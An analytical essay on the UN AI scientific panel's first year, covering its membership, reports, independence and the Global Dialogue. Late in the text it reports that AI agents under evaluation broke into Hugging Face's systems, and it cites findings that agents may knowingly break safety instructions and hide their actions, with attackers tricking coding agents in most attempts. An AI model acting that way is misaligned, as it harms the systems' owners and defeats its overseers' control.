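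By then the Panel will have presented two annual reports. A government that objects to a passage in either report cannot remove it, but it can argue for ending the Panel, narrowing its subject or giving states a right to approve its text. Knowing this, the experts might soften a finding about a powerful country, or pay more attention to subjects that many governments care about, such as access to computing power. The second response would make the reports more useful, but an outsider might struggle to distinguish it from the first.

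This power is much blunter than the IPCC's line-by-line approval, and no government can use it alone, because the Assembly can decide by vote. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over US objections. Most governments seem content with the Panel for now. In July 2026 the G77 praised it as an "independent, multidisciplinary and evidence-based" mechanism. The threat would become serious only if the Panel offended many governments at once or the G77 renewed its demand for a plenary.

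The Assembly does not have to take a decision in 2027, and the resolution has no expiry date. But the members' terms end in February 2029, and someone will have to appoint their successors. The zero draft would have let members serve a second term, but the final text does not mention one. Experts who hope to stay therefore cannot be sure whether they may, or whose approval they would need.

The same review will also receive the "common understandings" that governments reach through the 2027 Dialogue. Diplomats will be discussing priorities for AI governance, partly on the basis of the Panel's findings, while they consider whether and how the Panel should continue. A government could then offer to support the Panel's renewal in return for weaker language on governance, or demand a change to the Panel's mandate as a condition of agreeing to the rest.

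## The UN scientific panel on AI in its first year

Governments had left the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to write their own rules, but the Panel still had no members in the autumn of 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call, according to the Panel's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

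The panel's 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, and two of them are American. They include philosophers, doctors, lawyers and economists as well as computer scientists. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They had to present a report at the first Global Dialogue, only four months later.

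### A report in four months

UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records what the co-chairs told the General Assembly on 19 June about their working methods. Members had formed seven groups: AI science; uses in fields such as health and farming; economics; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and governance. They chose their own groups and could read every other group's drafts. After a meeting in Madrid in April, at least one volunteer from each group joined an editorial team, which met weekly and made the urgent decisions.

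In Madrid the members also discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion threatened to delay the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and either sign off on it or refuse. A refusal would appear at the end of the report but could not stop publication, and in the end no member refused. This arrangement resembles the dissenting footnotes that Morse and colleagues had proposed for governments.

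The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel called the report preliminary because it had not had time for a comprehensive review, and described it as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. The Panel's account of the process mentions no outside review before publication, whereas experts review an IPCC report twice.

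In the UN press release, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described the report's findings as "independently verified". The Panel had summarised other people's research, as its mandate requires, rather than verifying the findings itself, and it had yet to set up a way of consulting outside experts.

### Whose report it is

According to the report's opening disclaimers, the Panel "exercised full discretion" over the content, which represents "a broad consensus among its members", though no member has to endorse every point. The disclaimers add that the report does not represent the views of the UN and should not be read as the official position of any government or any member's employer.

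The claim of full discretion fits the UN's FAQ, which says that the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" and that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Governments had no draft to amend, so Country A in the earlier example could not have removed a warning about loss of control.

"Broad consensus" is harder to interpret. It let 40 people sign a long report without defending each sentence, but readers cannot tell which sentences some of them doubted. Ressa told the Assembly that when so many scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report therefore expressed the minimum level of their concern. If so, the members left out some stronger views, and governments cannot tell how many members shared them or why the others disagreed.

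A state can use the report without having negotiated it, but the disclaimer about governments also makes the report easier to disown than an IPCC summary the state has approved.

At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said "The science is here" and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He had no duty to stay neutral and was entitled to draw that conclusion from the findings. But he had also proposed the Panel's members, so a government that disliked his conclusion might doubt that the experts had left the choice to states.

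### Findings and advice

Many governments had wanted advice. At the June session, Uruguay, speaking for the G77, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. India aligned itself with the G77's statement but warned the Panel against "policy prescription". Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the Panel's role. The EU and the UK asked how the experts would stay within their mandate while signalling that a finding called for action.

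Bengio answered that the Panel made no recommendations, because making them would quickly politicise it. Countries could bring their own values and choices to the evidence at the Global Dialogue. Ressa agreed that policy was the governments' job, but moments later told them "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". She was speaking off the cuff, but the report, which the members had time to edit, is not entirely consistent on this either.

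A government could use many of the Panel's findings in several ways. Employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, but it does not recommend that other countries adopt Denmark's.

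It handles an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye similarly. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better at maths practice than students without AI, and those with a tutor that gave step-by-step hints did 127% better. When researchers tested them later, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The hints reduced that harm. An education ministry can use these results to judge products and still decide to spend the money on teachers instead.

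Elsewhere the Panel moves from a finding to something closer to advice.

| Subject | What the Panel reports | What it adds about policy |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive | The "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating systems |
| Chatbots and young people | Studies of mental health use found harmful responses in 9% of interactions | Banning all use by minors would block beneficial uses; "legal incentives are needed" for safer systems |
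| AI agents | Attackers tricked coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | Agents are "a step change that demands action" |
| Poorer countries | 118 countries take no part in major talks on AI governance | The Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" |
| International talks | Existing venues are "thematic, partial and ad hoc" | Platforms for dialogue are "critical"; one at the UN is "one promising option" |

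The last row concerns platforms where leading AI developers, governments and scientists could talk regularly. The Panel offers no evidence that such talks have reduced any risk, and it says in its list of evidence gaps that there is only thin evidence on how well governance instruments work. It could have reported that no existing venue includes every country all year round and let governments decide whether they wanted one, but it makes that decision for them by using the word "critical".

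The Panel is more cautious when it calls a UN platform "one promising option" and adds that it would complement the other venues. The UN does have the advantage of including everyone. But the Panel is a UN body with a UN secretariat, and it is suggesting more work for the UN, whose role in this field the United States had already objected to. At an IPCC approval session, an American delegate would probably have called the sentence prescriptive and had it removed. The remark about the Global Fund has the same weakness, since it favours a proposal by the official who selected the Panel's members.

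The Panel goes further in its passage on agents, where it wants rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to change so that society does "not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, that would rule out any system with even a slight chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever its benefits. Many people would support such a policy, but their support depends on how much risk they think the benefits justify.

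Most of this advice is general, and the Panel hedges much of it with "may" and "could". None of it calls for a particular country to pass a particular law. The advice probably got into the report because seven groups were writing quickly and no reviewer was assigned to catch it. The members may also have been trying to answer the question from the EU and the UK. They had no agreed way to say that a finding is serious enough to act on, so they used words like "critical" and "urgent".

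The Panel ends its report by offering governments more influence over its agenda. It promises to take account of the outcomes of the Global Dialogue and "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This offer partly fills a gap in the resolution, which gives states no procedure for requesting a study. The request for the 1.5°C report showed how useful a clear question from governments can be. But the Panel does not explain whether one government could set a task or only the whole Assembly, or whether the experts could refuse. The Panel also has only 40 part-time members, so a long list of requests could leave them too little time for subjects that governments would rather avoid.

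### Doubts about independence

A week after publication, Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the report did not establish the Panel's independence from states or industry, though they did not claim that anyone had captured the Panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed a scientific panel, so they were unlikely to oppose the idea.

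Tucker and colleagues could not tell whether governments had filtered the text or whether the Panel sets its own agenda. The disclaimers and the FAQ settle the question about the text. Bengio had told the Assembly that the members chose the themes they thought most pressing for policy, but he did not explain how they ranked them. Tucker and colleagues thought the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members, but the report's contents only partly support this. Two of its eight headline findings mainly concern the capabilities and control of advanced systems. The others include the concentration of the industry, neglected languages, and human rights. A published method for choosing topics would still have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

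Critics also complain about the Panel's funding. The Panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth came from the technology sector. It does not give the amounts, separate cash from in-kind help, or mention any conditions. Three rich countries and one fund are a narrow base for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and firms. Bengio asked the Assembly for more contributions in June, so the group of donors may still widen.

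Members also declare their interests, but the report does not include the declarations. Tucker and colleagues compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, where a committee reviews the forms in confidence. Ressa had told the Assembly that members keep their disclosures up to date, that few outsiders can attend meetings or see documents, and that members raise concerns about undue influence among themselves. The members have promised, as UN experts, to take no instructions from governments or anyone else. These precautions are sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether they work.

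The question matters partly because four of the Panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms, as Tony Oweke pointed out in a Council on Foreign Relations article published before the report. He doubted that the Panel could protect itself from the industry, since some of those firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. At the June session, with Oweke in the audience, Ressa mentioned him by name and accepted that the pull of governments and of an industry-funded field "is real", but told delegates, "We have held the line."

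Four people cannot outvote 36, and they may know things about advanced systems that academics don't. But neither Ressa nor the report mentioned any rule, like the one the ozone technology panel has, that excludes members from work involving their employers' interests.

Companies can also influence the findings without having anyone on the Panel. Tucker and colleagues note that the experts criticise developers for testing their own models, but then rely on evidence from developers or people close to them. The section on hacking, for example, cites Anthropic's own publications when it describes how an Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in a widely trusted operating system. It also cites Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month the year before. Mozilla's figures are a partial check on Anthropic's account because Mozilla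 makes the software that had the bugs. For many claims about unreleased models, no outsider could have provided even a partial check.

Critics who call the consensus "smoothed" are partly right. The report does not identify any finding that divided the members, and the sign-off procedure let them reject the whole report but not record a doubt about one paragraph. The Panel was better at reporting disagreement among other researchers. It presented economic forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and explained which assumptions led to the different results.

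The secretariat was contentious before the Panel existed. It sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall because this office has its own policy mandate. According to Oweke, governments had preferred to draw on several UN agencies rather than give that office the job, and had intended the UN's help to be purely administrative.

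A UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with help from staff at other agencies. Three people from the UN University helped draft and edit the report, and they answer to the Panel on matters of substance. Nine rapporteurs came from bodies that run their own AI programmes, such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The Panel has not explained what the rapporteurs did, so it is hard to judge whether governments should worry about their involvement.

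Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel made a political choice when it tried to define AI neutrally. The report's definition describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who design and train them. Salvaggio fears that laws based on this definition will overlook those people too. Elsewhere, the report traces harm to "design and deployment decisions" and notes that private firms make many of the important ones. But lawmakers often borrow definitions without the rest of the report, so the objection deserves an answer in the next edition.

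### Co-chairs who campaign

Bengio's position raises a separate difficulty. He chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and publicly urges governments to act on AI risk, as he did at the Security Council in September. In June he opened his briefing to the General Assembly by saying that "the urgency to act now" could not be overstated. Answering delegates later in the session, he said that recommending policy was not the Panel's role.

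The concern that the Safety Report may be biased therefore applies to the UN Panel too. A sceptical government could also question how much the two assessments confirm each other. The UN Panel repeatedly cites the second Safety Report, including for the evidence dilemma and for the claim that the public largely has to rely on developers' goodwill to ensure safety. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because the later one partly relies on the earlier one and the same person led both.

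There are good reasons for the arrangement too. The Panel's members elected Bengio. He shares the chair with Ressa, could not veto the majority's view, and had already led a large international review under a deadline. The UK asked in June about duplication between the two projects, and someone who knows both can help prevent it. A scientist who has concluded that a danger is serious does not become more impartial by keeping quiet about it. Governments know what Bengio thinks and can read the text with that in mind.

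Ressa also campaigns, but on a different subject. She told the Assembly that the world was in an "information Armageddon", and the report has a section on how AI can erode "the shared reality". That section may reflect the evidence, her influence or both. Each co-chair told delegates at one point in June that they were giving a personal view, but the UN's press release for the report quoted both in their official roles. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said that humanity on its present course would miss the technology's benefits, as Xinhua reported. Readers who saw only the release could not have distinguished the Panel's findings from the co-chairs' own warnings.

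A record of how the members argued and what they changed would be the best evidence of whether advocacy has affected the science. Without one, supporters can point to the moderate wording of much of the report, and opponents can point to its warnings about catastrophe.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Panel published its report on a Wednesday, and the Dialogue opened in Geneva the following Monday. South Korea had asked in June to see the text early so that delegations could prepare, but the co-chairs could offer only an outline then. The UN's page for the report has the executive summary in all six official languages but the full version only in English and French, so ministries that work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish had only the summary in their working language.

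Delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, attended the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Over 1,000 companies, universities, campaign groups and other organisations also took part. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, chaired the meeting with Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar. After the Panel's presentation, López told reporters, "We already have the scientific evidence, as we saw today" (UN Transcripts' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

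Delegates did not have to decide how to act on the panel's evidence, because the Dialogue produces only a co-chairs' summary and contributions to later UN talks, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. They therefore had no text that could prompt a dispute like the one in Katowice, where climate negotiators argued over whether to "welcome" a scientific report or merely "note" it. The calm reception in Geneva does not show how governments would have treated the findings if an obligation had depended on them.

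The 18-page summary that López and Tammsaar published on 8 September identifies four areas of emerging agreement. One is that AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build what the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* calls "capacity, not access alone". Another is that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.

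The phrase about capacity is close to one of the Panel's own headlines, that the AI divide concerns the capacity to influence the technology as well as access to it. The co-chairs may have taken the idea from the report, but the G77 had been asking for help with capacity since the 2025 negotiations and probably would have done so in Geneva without any report. The protection of children also stood out in the summary, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The Panel had covered that at length too, but Brookings describes commitments on child safety at another 2026 summit, so governments already cared about it.

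Governments remained divided on the subjects where agreement would matter most for rule-making. The co-chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

### The Panel turns to shorter briefs

The Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the opening of the Assembly's new session. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), draws the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the more serious one that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions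 and hide what they are doing.

The difference matters for policy. Companies could deal with careless security by following practices they already know, but if training itself produces agents that look for ways around their restrictions, safeguards that work today may fail once the agents can understand and plan around them. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

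Unlike the Safety Report, whose last edition came out in February, this brief gave governments an expert account of a major incident within months. Faster publication meant less checking. The Panel issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. According to the press release, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one break-in, although the experts compared it with wider research on agents that pursue the wrong goals.

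The brief may also test the limits of the Panel's mandate. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security", a phrase diplomats associate with states acting together against threats to peace. The Panel is not allowed to assess military AI, and Russia reminded the co-chairs of this in June. Its July report left out military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technology. Agents that break into computers across borders are harder to classify as military or civilian, since the same behaviour could be an accident at a company or part of an attack by a state.

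A later brief covers AI capacity-building, which many developing countries had asked for. The UN Innovation Network's 20 November notice, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, summarises the brief's main finding that countries can benefit from AI without building their own frontier models. Systems designed for specific tasks have already helped in health and agriculture. But models often perform worse in languages with little training data, and users can get around safety protections more easily in some of these languages. Countries can check for these problems with tests written with native speakers.

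Neither subject was among the briefs the Panel had named in July, which included the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The experts were responding to an unexpected event with one brief and to a long-standing request from most UN members with the other. That flexibility makes the briefs more useful, and together they offer something to both governments worried about advanced AI and those worried about being left behind.

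### Preparing for May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In October the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair it. Their task is harder than López and Tammsaar's because they must also lead the talks on the "common understandings" that states are to agree before the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

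In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Joris de Mooij suggests using the Panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for these consultations. The Panel's findings could, for example, help the chairs choose themes. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity use incident reporting, as the September brief points out, so states could discuss whether to set up something similar for AI agents. They would still have to decide who reports, to whom, and what companies may keep secret.

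So far states have mostly listened to the science, praised it and asked for more. They have asked the experts detailed questions, and three governments have helped pay for the work. The Dialogue's summary overlaps with the report in places, but it doesn't commit anyone to anything. The common understandings will be the first text that governments negotiate with the Panel's findings available to them, though they need not contain any obligations either.

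The Panel plans to have its first full annual report ready for the same meeting. South Korea, which wanted more time with the preliminary report, will now help set the timetable. If the new report again appears only days before the Dialogue, diplomats will have based most of their consultations on the preliminary report and any briefs the Panel has published by then.
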